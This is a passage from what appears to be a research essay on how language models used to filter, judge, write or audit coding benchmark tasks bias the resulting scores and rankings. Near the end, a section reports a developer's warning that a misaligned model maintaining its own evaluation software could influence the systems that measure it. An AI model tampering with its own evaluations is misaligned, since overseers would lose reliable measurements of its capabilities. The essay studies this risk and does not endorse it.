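The rankings were unstable even without this effect. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set. After filtering with a large version of DeBERTa, one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. Scores on the filtered MNLI and SNLI sets mostly fell between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank by several places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on which model had done the filtering.

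Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that this instability may simply arise when a test becomes so hard that all the models score near chance. In either case, leaderboard rankings based on a filtered set may be unreliable.

On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may get some questions right that strong ones miss, or that they may rely on shortcuts that work on a different set of questions. Either would make the covariance in the formula negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the score.

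These models were small by current standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and they answered questions by choosing labels. The penalty is probably a different size for coding agents, but the same mechanism should apply, because the algebra holds whenever some tasks are harder for a model than others.

### Failure filters collect broken tasks

A model can fail a task because the task is hard or because it is broken, and a failure filter keeps both kinds. Phang and colleagues found signs of this in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each test question. The labellers agreed less on the questions that survived filtering, and agreement fell further as the filtering model got stronger. The easy questions removed in the first round had high agreement throughout. Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since some questions are ambiguous, but it does mean that the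 comparison between models increasingly rested on the questions with the most disputed answers.

The equivalent in coding is a task whose hidden test requires a `DurationError` that the issue never mentions. Almost every agent fails such a task, so a filter that keeps the tasks a model fails will almost always keep it. Suppose 5% of a pool is broken like this, and the filtering model fails all of those tasks. The share of broken tasks in the finished benchmark then depends on how many of the sound tasks the model solves.

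| Sound tasks the filtering model solves | Broken tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% |
| 95% | 51.3% |

A stronger filtering model therefore produces a benchmark that looks harder and contains more faults. Brand and Denain found 14 invalid tasks among 40 that the top submissions had all failed, which shows how concentrated the faults can become. This concentration is also why auditors often start from failed tasks.

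Builders can guard against this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 coding tasks that practising engineers wrote for a benchmark. Each engineer ran Claude Opus 5 on the new task five times and had to investigate if every run scored zero, since a broken grader would also produce all zeros. The benchmark's software also builds a task only if the reference solution gets full marks and the untouched code gets none. This check catches tasks that nobody can pass, but not the `DurationError` test, because the maintainer's own fix passes it.

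Success filters remove tasks that no agent can pass, and solving a task is some evidence that its description contains enough information. But these filters also keep tasks that the model passed by exploiting a weak test, and they favour tests that match the model's habits. For example, a test that requires "1h 30" to be parsed as one hour and thirty seconds will stay if the model parses it that way, although many correct solutions would fail. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* keeps only the review comments that a coding agent can resolve, so it could have both problems.

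A success filter also limits how difficult the benchmark can be. A stronger model may solve many tasks that the builder model can't, but the filter removes most of those tasks, so the benchmark is unlikely to show the stronger model's lead.

### Seven models choose aider's exercises

Some builders filter with several models at once. aider (2024), a tool for programming with a language model in the terminal, built its polyglot benchmark this way. The previous benchmark had 133 Python exercises, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 112, and each new record came from solving one or two more. The polyglot benchmark was meant to spread the top models' scores between about 5% and 50%.

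The pool was 697 exercises in six languages from Exercism, a website for practising programming. Seven models attempted all of them, and the new benchmark kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. Of these, 66 were solved by no model, 61 by exactly one, 50 by two and 48 by three. The other 472 exercises were dropped, including 258 that all seven models solved.

aider then published scores for ten models. Seven of them appear to be the models that chose the exercises.

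| Model | Score | Helped to choose the exercises? |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (high effort) | 61.7% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.3% | Yes |
| Gemini experimental 1206 | 38.2% | No |
| o1-mini | 32.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | 22.2% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat V2.5 | 17.8% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.0% | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | Yes |

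In the selection run, the seven models solved 66% of the full pool on average, but only 19.4% of the exercises the filter kept. Their published scores average 21.5%, or 339 solved exercises in total, compared with 305 in the selection run, so the published scores can't all have been copied from that run. If they come from fresh runs of the same models, the average recovered only about 2 points of the 47-point drop, and very little of the drop was due to bad luck in the selection run.

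Filtering can change the ranking because it doesn't lower every model's score equally. Only seven of the ten models' results determined which exercises were kept. Suppose three of the six other models in that group solved an exercise. If Haiku failed it, the exercise was kept, but if Haiku solved it, the count rose to four and the exercise was removed. Haiku had therefore failed every exercise of this kind that was kept, while o1, whose results weren't used in the selection, could still solve them later.

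The filter excluded 53 exercises that exactly four of the seven models solved, one more than the limit allowed. Each of those four would have kept its success if its own result hadn't counted, so the models lost 212 successes this way, or about 30 each. One way to remove the effect is to choose exercises for each model using only the other six models' results. In the selection run, this would raise the average score from 19.4% to about 22% if at most two of the six could have solved an exercise, or to about 29% if the limit were three. The actual limit of three out of seven lies between those two, so counting a model's own result lowered its score by somewhere between 3 and 10 points in that run. A fresh run would restore part of that loss.

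This effect is large enough to cast doubt on some of the rankings. Gemini 2.0 Flash finished 4.4 points above DeepSeek V2.5, but of the two, only DeepSeek's results were used to choose the exercises. The selection is unlikely to explain all of o1's 16-point lead over Sonnet, especially since it also used results from three other OpenAI models, which would tend to lower o1's score.

Spreading the vote over seven models still reduces how much a model's own successes lower its score. When one model does all the filtering, the filter removes every task it solved in that run. With seven, a model's vote removes a task it solved only if the other six votes would not have removed it anyway.

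### Newer coding benchmarks

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages that DeepSeek models wrote and checked. To filter by outcome, the researchers had a fairly small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and they removed only the problems it solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

That rule is much gentler than dropping everything a model solves once. It would give the invented models A and B scores of 44.7% and 47.4%, so equally good models would score less than 3 points apart. But the top AutoCodeBench scores are also close. Among models in reasoning mode, Claude Opus 4 came first with 52.4%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a relative of the filtering model, scored 50.2%. If filtering lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by a point or two, removing that penalty would move it past several rivals. DeepSeek-R1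 may also have gained from its family's role in writing the problems, and the published score doesn't show how large each effect was.

The difficulty labels are a bigger concern than the filter. Chou and colleagues call a problem hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small model, failed all ten attempts at it, as it did on 2,428 of the 3,920 problems. Comparing models on only the hard problems therefore applies a severe failure filter. In the invented example, keeping only the tasks A fails ten times in a row would leave A with a score of about 10% and B with 30%. The hard problems probably overrepresent the weaknesses of the DeepSeek family.

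Chou and colleagues also used their evaluation results to make a smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite, with 1,586 problems. The models that produced those results are therefore builder models for the smaller version, even if they weren't used to build the original.

Some builders replace easy tasks instead of dropping them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems on which strong models now score close to the maximum. Of 80 problems in its hard category, 57 no longer challenged the frontier models in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote harder variants of such problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same for the medium category. Filters for quality and difficulty cut the 90 validated variants to 64. These and 27 difficult originals make up a new 91-problem benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus.

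Gemini models may find it easier to follow problems that Gemini wrote, which would raise their scores, while the difficulty filter lowers the scores of the models whose failures were used to select the problems. If the same model is used for both writing and filtering, these biases partly cancel, but they aren't necessarily the same size.

Some benchmarks that people write by hand also use outcome filters. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues allowed no AI help with task ideas or reference solutions, but they chose the final 100 tasks for their difficulty against current frontier models. They then tested seven frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

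If the engineers' test runs on Claude Opus 5 influenced which tasks survived, the filter probably lowered Opus 5.5's score more than GPT-6 Astra's, and the true gap between them would be wider than 3.6 points. If the selection drew equally on all seven models, it would mostly lower every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Either way, selection helps explain one of the benchmark's headline results, that no task was fully solved by every model, because the builders had looked for tasks like that.

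### Writing new tasks against one model's mistakes

A builder can also study a model's mistakes and write new tasks to trigger them. For example, if a model keeps mishandling spaces between units in the duration library, the builder might write ten more parsing tasks in which spaces matter.

People filtered questions by a model's failures before language models could. Human writers created ANLI, a set of questions like those in MNLI, by trying to fool a particular model and seeing immediately whether they had succeeded. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. When Phang and colleagues tested a range of models on the second and third rounds, most did about as well as guessing. RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse, as might be expected on questions written to mislead it.

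Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, automate the process with a system called BenchHarness. They used it to build 16 benchmarks with images, audio and text, each with 200 questions. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the questions, and a smaller model supplied the mistakes: Qwen3.8-27B for images with text, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash for anything with audio. A round of refinement has four steps:

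1. The smaller model answers the current questions.
2. GPT-6.1-Sol checks that each wrong answer is really wrong, and compares it with correct answers to similar questions.
3. It writes guidance on what misled the model and how to build questions with the same trap.
4. It writes new questions from the original source material using that guidance, and the smaller model takes the new test.

Nine of the benchmarks went through one round and five went through two. Target-Speaker Tracking and Lyric Interference had none.

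The second step checks for questions with wrong answer keys. An ordinary failure filter would count correct answers to these questions as mistakes, and the system would learn to write more questions like them. However, the check depends on GPT-6.1-Sol, which also wrote the key.

Both Qwen models appear in the results, so we can look for a penalty. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash came first of five models on all nine audio benchmarks, so any penalty was too small to remove its lead. The two unrefined benchmarks can be used as a rough comparison.

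| Lead of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash over | Average on two unrefined benchmarks | Average on seven refined benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 9.3 points | 16.1 points |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25.5 points | 30.6 points |

If refinement had hurt Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash more than other models, its lead should have shrunk on the refined benchmarks, but it grew. This is weak evidence, because the nine benchmarks test different skills and only two went unrefined. The traps may also have caught the weaker models just as often. Most models of a given time can make the same mistakes, and questions based on those mistakes are then hard for most of them, though ANLI shows that this isn't always the case.

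GPT-6.1-Sol scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven image benchmarks, while Qwen3.8-27B scored between 57.5% and 68%. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the questions and answers, which probably raised its scores, and the questions targeted Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes, which probably lowered its scores. These effects alone can't explain a gap of about 30 points, but the true difference may be smaller than the measured one.

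### Keeping only the middle

Many builders drop the easiest and hardest tasks. This is reasonable, because a task that every model solves, or that none solves, doesn't help determine which model is better. Small benchmarks need all the information they can get. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) notes that on 48 tasks, even in the best case, a standard paired test can't separate two agents less than 12.5 points apart.

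*ContextBench* (2026) tests how well coding agents find the relevant parts of a codebase. It drops tasks that most models solve, tasks on which strong and weak models do about equally well, and tasks that need very little context. This filtering stage removed more tasks than any other, leaving about 1,500. A manual check of the annotations then reduced the total to about 1,200.

Choosing tasks on which models differ exaggerates the differences between their scores. Suppose A solves 60 of 100 tasks and B solves 55. Both solve 50, A alone solves 10, B alone solves 5, and neither solves the other 35. If the builder keeps only the 15 tasks on which they disagree, A scores 67% and B scores 33%. A still leads, but by 33 points instead of 5. Some of those 15 disagreements were luck, so the gap would narrow if both models attempted those tasks again, though usually not to 5 points.

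If a benchmark's builder keeps only the tasks that a single model solved on one attempt and failed on another, that model's score moves towards 50%. For example, a strong model with a 50%, 90% and 90% chance of solving three equally common kinds of task averages 77% on the full pool and 67% on the filtered one. A weak model with chances of 10%, 10% and 50% goes from 23% to 33% when the tasks are filtered by its own attempts.

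Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty also distorts estimates of what an agent costs to run. Srinivasan and Menzies studied this with records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs. Their main data cover 34 runs on 48 tasks from a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. They kept the tasks that between 30% and 70% of runs solved, and used those to estimate the cost of a run on all 48. The typical estimate was 20.4% too low. On CORE-Bench, a programming benchmark unrelated to the code-search benchmark of the same name, it was 16.6% too low.

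This happens because agents spend more on tasks they can't solve. The 20 hardest SWE-bench tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the 27 in the middle, because agents tend to keep searching, editing and testing when nothing works. Only one task was easy enough to fall above the 70% limit, so the filter mainly removed hard, expensive tasks. A team that budgets from such a sample will set aside too little for its hardest tasks.

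A random sample of tasks did much better, with estimates 1.5% too low on SWE-bench and 6.7% too low on CORE-Bench. The mid-range filter in this comparison had an unrealistic advantage because it used the true solve rates, which nobody knows before running the agents. A practical version uses a tenth of its budget on random attempts to estimate those rates, and selects other tasks when it runs out of suitable ones. Its cost estimate for SWE-bench was only 2.7% too low, largely because its sample was less selective.

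## What happens when a model judges which tasks are fit to keep?

A judgement filter keeps or drops a task based on a model's assessment of it, without requiring any model to attempt the task first. The assessment can still favour the model that makes it. A model judging whether an issue is clear will tend to approve issues it interprets correctly, which it is also more likely to solve. Experiments show that different models keep noticeably different tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes the judging model's own score on a coding benchmark.

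### How an opinion can shift a score

Suppose an issue in the duration library is a request to support "1h 30". The hidden test requires a result of 5,400 seconds, or one hour and thirty minutes, but model A interprets "1h 30" as one hour and thirty seconds. If A sees only the issue, it judges the text clear, so the builder keeps the task and A later fails it. If A also sees the test, it may report that the test is wrong or the issue ambiguous, because the test contradicts its interpretation. The builder then drops a task that A would have failed.

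Removing even a few such tasks can change how models compare. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks. A misreads ten tasks and fails them all, while B solves six of the ten. If the builder removes those ten because A judges them unfit, without ever looking at solve rates, A has solved 50 of the remaining 90 (55.6%) and B has solved 44 (48.9%). This puts two tied models nearly 7 points apart.

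The formulas for outcome filters are special cases of a more general one. Let k be the chance that a filter keeps a task, and k̄ the average of k over the pool. For a model with solving chances p and average m:

score after any filter = m + Cov(p, k) / k̄

Setting k to 1 − p_A gives the failure filter, and setting it to p_A gives the success filter. Subtracting B's score from A's gives:

change in A's lead over B = Cov(p_A − p_B, k) / k̄

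A judge that removes tasks nobody can solve raises every model's score without changing the lead. The lead changes only if the judge tends to keep tasks on which one of the models does better. A judge's opinion usually predicts what A can solve less accurately than an attempt by A does, so this bias is probably smaller than with an outcome filter.

A model acting as judge can also lead the builder to drop tasks that the model would have solved. It may notice a second possible reading of an issue and call the issue ambiguous, even though it would have picked the right reading as an agent.

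### Different judges keep different tasks

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) compares three models as judges of whether SWE-bench issues are clear enough to solve. Human annotators had already labelled the tasks, and the study kept only those on which they all agreed. The Python test set has 282 clear tasks and 18 unclear ones. With a plain prompt, the published rates correspond to these counts:

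| Judge | Unclear tasks it caught, of 18 | Clear tasks it would discard, of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 16 |

A builder who used DeepSeek would lose 46 good tasks to remove nine bad ones. With Qwen, the builder would lose no good tasks but leave twelve unclear ones in the benchmark. Of 547 clear tasks in seven other programming languages, Qwen discarded 4.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna 20.3% and DeepSeek 26.9%.

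The share of clear tasks that a judge discards depends as much on the labelling method as on the model. With SPICE, an earlier method that gives the judge a checklist, GPT-5.6 Luna became the strictest of the three models on Python and discarded 28.7% of the clear tasks. The paper's own method, ExLabel, gives the judge lessons drawn from earlier human labels. With ExLabel, all three models discarded less than 3% of the clear Python tasks.

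These were easy cases, since all the annotators agreed on them, and the judges would probably differ more on disputed tasks. But the counts don't show which tasks each judge discarded. If DeepSeek would have done as well, relative to other models, on the 46 tasks it discarded as on the rest, the filter would shrink the benchmark without favouring DeepSeek.

### SWE-rebench and the projects an agent can install

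Before anyone can judge a task, a model has to get the task's project running. In SWE-rebench, this step removes far more tasks than the judges do.

In the first version, Badertdinov and colleagues used the difficulty label from their fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to filter tasks for the 294-task benchmark behind their leaderboard. A task could enter only if its label was below 3, meaning low to moderate difficulty. In validation, the fine-tuned model identified 71% of the tasks that people expected to take over an hour, but people expected about 40% of the tasks it labeled hard to take an hour or less.

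The original Qwen model was therefore tested on a benchmark after a fine-tuned copy of it had removed the tasks that looked hard. This probably raised most models' scores. The copy was trained on human labels, which should have brought its judgments closer to what people find hard and so limited any special advantage for Qwen.

The second version of SWE-rebench covers 20 programming languages and serves mainly as training data. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports how many candidate tasks survived each stage.

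| Stage | Tasks left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to an issue, with tests, from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Project runs, and at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Judges approve the issue text | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The second stage removed 93% of the tasks. Some had no suitable test, but many came from projects that the set-up agent couldn't install. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, had one attempt at each repository and succeeded on about a fifth.

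To test how much the model and the number of attempts matter, Badertdinov and colleagues used 103 tasks, each from a different repository, that already had working, human-written instructions. They counted an automated set-up as a success only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual one.

| Set-up method | Success with one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
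| Fixed sequence of model calls, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| Interactive agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.4% | 46.1% |
| Interactive agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, longest context | 27.1% | 62.7% |

With the strongest set-up, allowing only one attempt per repository would exclude more than half of those the agent could install within ten. Much of that loss is random, so it makes the benchmark smaller without biasing it. The remaining 37% of repositories are a bigger concern, because the agent failed on them in all ten attempts. Typical causes included the wrong compiler version, missing system libraries and packages that require a private login. Projects that need several services or an external database are also largely missing, because the pipeline packs each project into a single container.

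The surviving tasks therefore come disproportionately from projects with conventional builds. Agents probably find such projects easier, so this selection should raise all agents' scores. It could also hide differences between agents, if some handle awkward builds better than others. Badertdinov and colleagues did not score Qwen3-Coder-480B, so any gain for Qwen in particular would not show in their results.

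GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as judges, each rating the issue text. When Badertdinov and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b flagged 24% of the unclear issues, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 18% and GLM-4.7 flagged 10%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 5%, though it was rarely wrong when it flagged one.

When gpt-oss-120b saw the reference solution and tests along with the issue, it caught 10% of the unclear issues instead of 24%, but a larger share of its objections were correct. An issue may look clearer to a model that already has the answer. Badertdinov and colleagues used the prompt with the solution and tests in their pipeline because they wanted as few mistaken objections as possible.

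Their description of how the three verdicts combine doesn't seem to fit their experiment. They say a task stays only if all three judges approve it, which gives each judge a veto. Vetoes should catch more unclear issues than one judge does alone, yet the consensus setting in the experiment caught just 6%. That fits the opposite rule, which drops a task only when all three judges object. Judging by the published figures, that rule would have dropped less than 3% of the annotated tasks. The pipeline's actual filter dropped 20% of the tasks that reached it, including some with sensitive information, so it probably does use vetoes.

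When any one of the three judges can veto a task, each can remove the tasks that it alone misreads, so all three may score a little higher than models that had no vote. Requiring three objections prevents one model's misreading from removing a task.

Seven models then attempted 300 of the finished tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 25.2%. The three judges came second (GLM-4.7, 21.3%), fifth (DeepSeek-V3.2, 17.4%) and last (gpt-oss-120b, 8.8%). Badertdinov and colleagues ran this test to find faults in the tasks. They didn't repeat it with other judges, so the ranking can't show whether the filter helped any model.

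After these runs, gpt-oss-120b labelled the tasks again for specific faults, such as a test that expects a name the task never states. Users can keep only the tasks without such a label, and so filter by the model's judgement after publication. In a small sample, GLM-4.7 solved 28% of these tasks on the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22%, the reverse of their order on the 300 tasks. The reversal could easily be chance, but filtering could change the ranking, so a leaderboard based on a filtered subset should name the model that did the filtering.

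### Claude's two jobs in Harvest

Harvest, Meta's benchmark of requests that its developers typed to a coding assistant, uses a model's judgement at two points. The pipeline that builds it, REAP, works in this order:

1. It collects conversations that led to a merged code change, and excludes any change that came from more than one conversation.
2. It removes automated messages and requests that name the finished change, which an agent could look up.
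3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifies each remaining request, and the pipeline keeps those in a testable category.
4. The pipeline reverts the merged change in the current codebase and drops the task if other changes get in the way.
5. A Meta service proposes tests that the changed files might affect. Claude looks up the code of each test and keeps those with a real connection to the change.
6. The pipeline runs the remaining tests three times without the change and keeps those that fail on the third run. The first two are warm-ups, because new test environments often fail for unrelated reasons.

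Tens of thousands of code changes yielded 132 tasks. Jha and colleagues checked Claude's work on both of its jobs against human judgement. The paper's first two authors labelled the samples independently and then settled their disagreements.

| | Is the request testable? | Is the test relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 100 | 50 |
| Claude agreed with the final human label | 87 | 43 |
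| Claude kept it, people would have dropped it | 3 | 3 |
| Claude dropped it, people would have kept it | 10 | 4 |
| The two people agreed before discussion | 85% | 70% |

Claude agreed with the final labels at least as often as the two people had agreed with each other. When it judged requests, most of its mistakes removed good tasks and few let bad ones in, a balance that Jha and colleagues reasonably prefer.

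The sample may understate how many testable requests Claude drops. It contained 50 requests that Claude had kept and 50 that it had dropped. Of the kept requests, 6% were untestable, and 20% of the dropped ones were testable. Claude therefore kept 82% of the testable requests in the sample, but that figure would change with the share of requests it drops in practice. If it kept 200 of 1,000 requests with the same error rates, it would keep 188 testable requests and drop 160, so it would keep only 54% of the testable ones.

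High agreement with people also doesn't rule out a bias. In five of the ten wrongly dropped requests, Claude treated a request for a code change, such as "Can you add some logs", as a request to investigate. No one has tested whether Claude makes the same mistake as an agent. If it does, it would investigate, leave the code alone and fail the tests, so removing these requests would spare it some failures.

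Using only merged code selects for tasks the assistant completed successfully, which should favour the model behind the assistant and related models. For this version of Harvest, Jha and colleagues used only conversations in which the developer typed one request and the assistant changed the code without further guidance. They identify the assistant only as a single production tool, so it is unclear which of the five evaluated models this bias would favour.

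The pipeline drops some kinds of task more than others. Jha and colleagues compared it with an earlier version that ran the tests before Claude judged their relevance. The new order kept every task that fixed types, builds or code style, but only about 84% of feature requests and 60% of tasks that removed unused code. Deleting unused code rarely makes a failing test pass, and Claude had trouble linking tests in newly added files to the change. The pipeline also excludes documentation, purely visual changes and debugging over several exchanges. Jha and colleagues say the solve rates apply to a part of the work at Meta that is probably cleaner and better specified.

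Solve rates on Harvest ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, averaged over three runs per model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower.

Sonnet 4.5 therefore didn't win the benchmark it had helped to filter. This is weak evidence about bias, because Sonnet would probably have trailed on a neutral benchmark too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests and risks released with the model, lists scores of 51.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 65.4% for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With a gap that large, Sonnet could have gained a few points on Harvest from bias and still trailed.

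Jha and colleagues compared two orderings of the REAP pipeline, but both used Claude. They didn't test for a bias directly by rerunning REAP with a classifier from another developer.

### OpenAI audits two benchmarks

Models also judge tasks in benchmarks that are already in use. OpenAI published two audits of such benchmarks in 2026, and both used models' attempts at the tasks to choose which ones reviewers would read.

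OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's own model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) flawed. In most of these, the tests required details or features that were missing from the task description.

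Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because the engineers didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions are likely to be among them.

An audit based on a model's failures can also miss over-strict tests, especially if the model saw the original fix in training and can therefore pass tests that would reject most independent solutions. OpenAI found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning.

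OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged tasks that looked faulty. Each flagged task then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined the task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged the task.

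| Step | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged the task | 286 | 39.1% |
| Agents and a researcher judged it broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| Engineers judged it broken | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The estimate leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed, because neither group reviewed them. If one in twenty of those were broken, there would be about 22 more, and the broken share based on the engineers' reviews would rise from 34% to 37%. If engineers had read a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found no faults, the broken share among the 445 would probably be below 5%.

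The two reviews also weren't fully independent. The engineers first formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution, but they could consult the pipeline's analysis before choosing a label. Their labels overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents and the researcher chose it in 4.1% (about 30 tasks). Such tests inflate scores, so a benchmark that relied on the agents' review alone would keep more of the tasks that are too easy to pass.

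OpenAI still makes a good case for using agents. The issues and tests come from years of discussion between developers, and finding a mismatch between them can mean reading the description, the tests, the fix, the surrounding code and several failed attempts. Agents can do this for hundreds of tasks at a depth that was previously too expensive. They were also more cautious than the engineers, calling fewer tasks broken. Human review had let flawed tasks into SWE-bench Verified, even though three people checked every task before its release. OpenAI nevertheless calls for new benchmarks written by experienced developers, with people overseeing the whole process.

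### Correct removals can still favour one model

An audit that examines only the tasks that one model failed can bias the scores, even if the auditor never makes a mistake and removes only defective tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 defective ones. Models A and B each pass 50 of the sound tasks. Of the defective tasks, both models fail 10, only A fails 5, and only B fails the other 5. Each model therefore passes 5 defective tasks and scores 55 in total.

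| Defective tasks removed | Tasks left | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55 (55.0%) | 55 (55.0%) |
| The 15 that A failed | 85 | 55 (64.7%) | 50 (58.8%) |
| The 10 that both failed | 90 | 55 (61.1%) | 55 (61.1%) |
| All 20 | 80 | 50 (62.5%) | 50 (62.5%) |

An audit of A's failures removes 15 defective tasks and gives A a lead of 5.9 points over B, an equally good model. B loses its five lucky passes, but A keeps its own five because nobody examines the tasks that A passed. An audit of B's failures would give B the same lead.

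Removing only the tasks that both models failed preserves the tie, even though half of the defective tasks remain. Similarly, all five top submissions had failed the 14 invalid tasks that Brand and Denain found, so deleting those tasks wouldn't favour any of the five over another.

OpenAI's list of 82 flawed tasks is closer to the second row of the table, because o3's failures determined which tasks the engineers reviewed. If someone deleted those tasks and republished the leaderboard, o3 would lose few successes, and closely related models probably wouldn't lose many either. A model from another developer might lose more. OpenAI avoided this problem by dropping the whole benchmark from its reports, but the risk is greater when builders remove tasks from a benchmark and keep using it.

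### Models that maintain their own evaluations

A model can affect its score without changing the tasks, because developers now use models to maintain the software that runs each evaluation. That software starts the agent, gives it tools, enforces time limits and reads the results.

Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively, through the Claude Code programming tool, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the systems that measure its capabilities, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

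Anthropic judged that the risk with Opus 4.6 wasn't significant, for two reasons. It considers models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason may be partly circular, because Opus 4.6 helped to maintain the evaluations used to look for that evidence and to analyse their results.

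Even honest debugging can bias a benchmark if one model's results get more of it than another's. Suppose the scoring software misreads one answer format and gives those answers zero. If Claude's score looks oddly low as a result, someone will ask Claude to find out why, and Claude will fix the fault. If the fault affects a rival's answers instead, the low score may look normal and the fault may go unfixed.

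The software around a model can change its score substantially. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 57.5% with a general-purpose agent program and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. That 7-point difference indicates how much choices about evaluation software could affect results, though it is unrelated to who debugged what. Anthropic used the higher figure in its main comparison.

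*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. It also says that outside testers had only days to examine the model.

Anthropic has since become less confident about its models in general. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This weakens the argument that a model from Anthropic's usual training can safely maintain the software that evaluates it, though it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 interfered with its own tests.

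## Does a model do better on task descriptions it has rewritten?

A model probably does slightly better on task descriptions in its own wording, but a rewrite can change much more than the wording. The model may add details from the reference solution, leave out facts it treats as obvious, or settle an ambiguity in its own way. These changes can move solve rates by more than ten points. Added details help most models, while omissions can favour the model that did the rewriting.

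Builders rewrite task descriptions for several reasons. Issues and commit messages are often too vague to work from, or don't name a function that the hidden tests call. Rewording a public task makes it harder for a model to recall a solution it memorised with the original text. Other builders want descriptions that resemble what people type to a coding assistant, which tends to be short and spread over several messages.

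### One bug report and its rewrite

Suppose a user of the duration library reports a problem with the function that turns seconds into text:

> `format_duration(5400)` gives me 90m. I'd like 1h 30m, and skip the zeros please. Our numbers come out of a spreadsheet, so they look like 5400.0. Negative ones should be an error instead of garbage.

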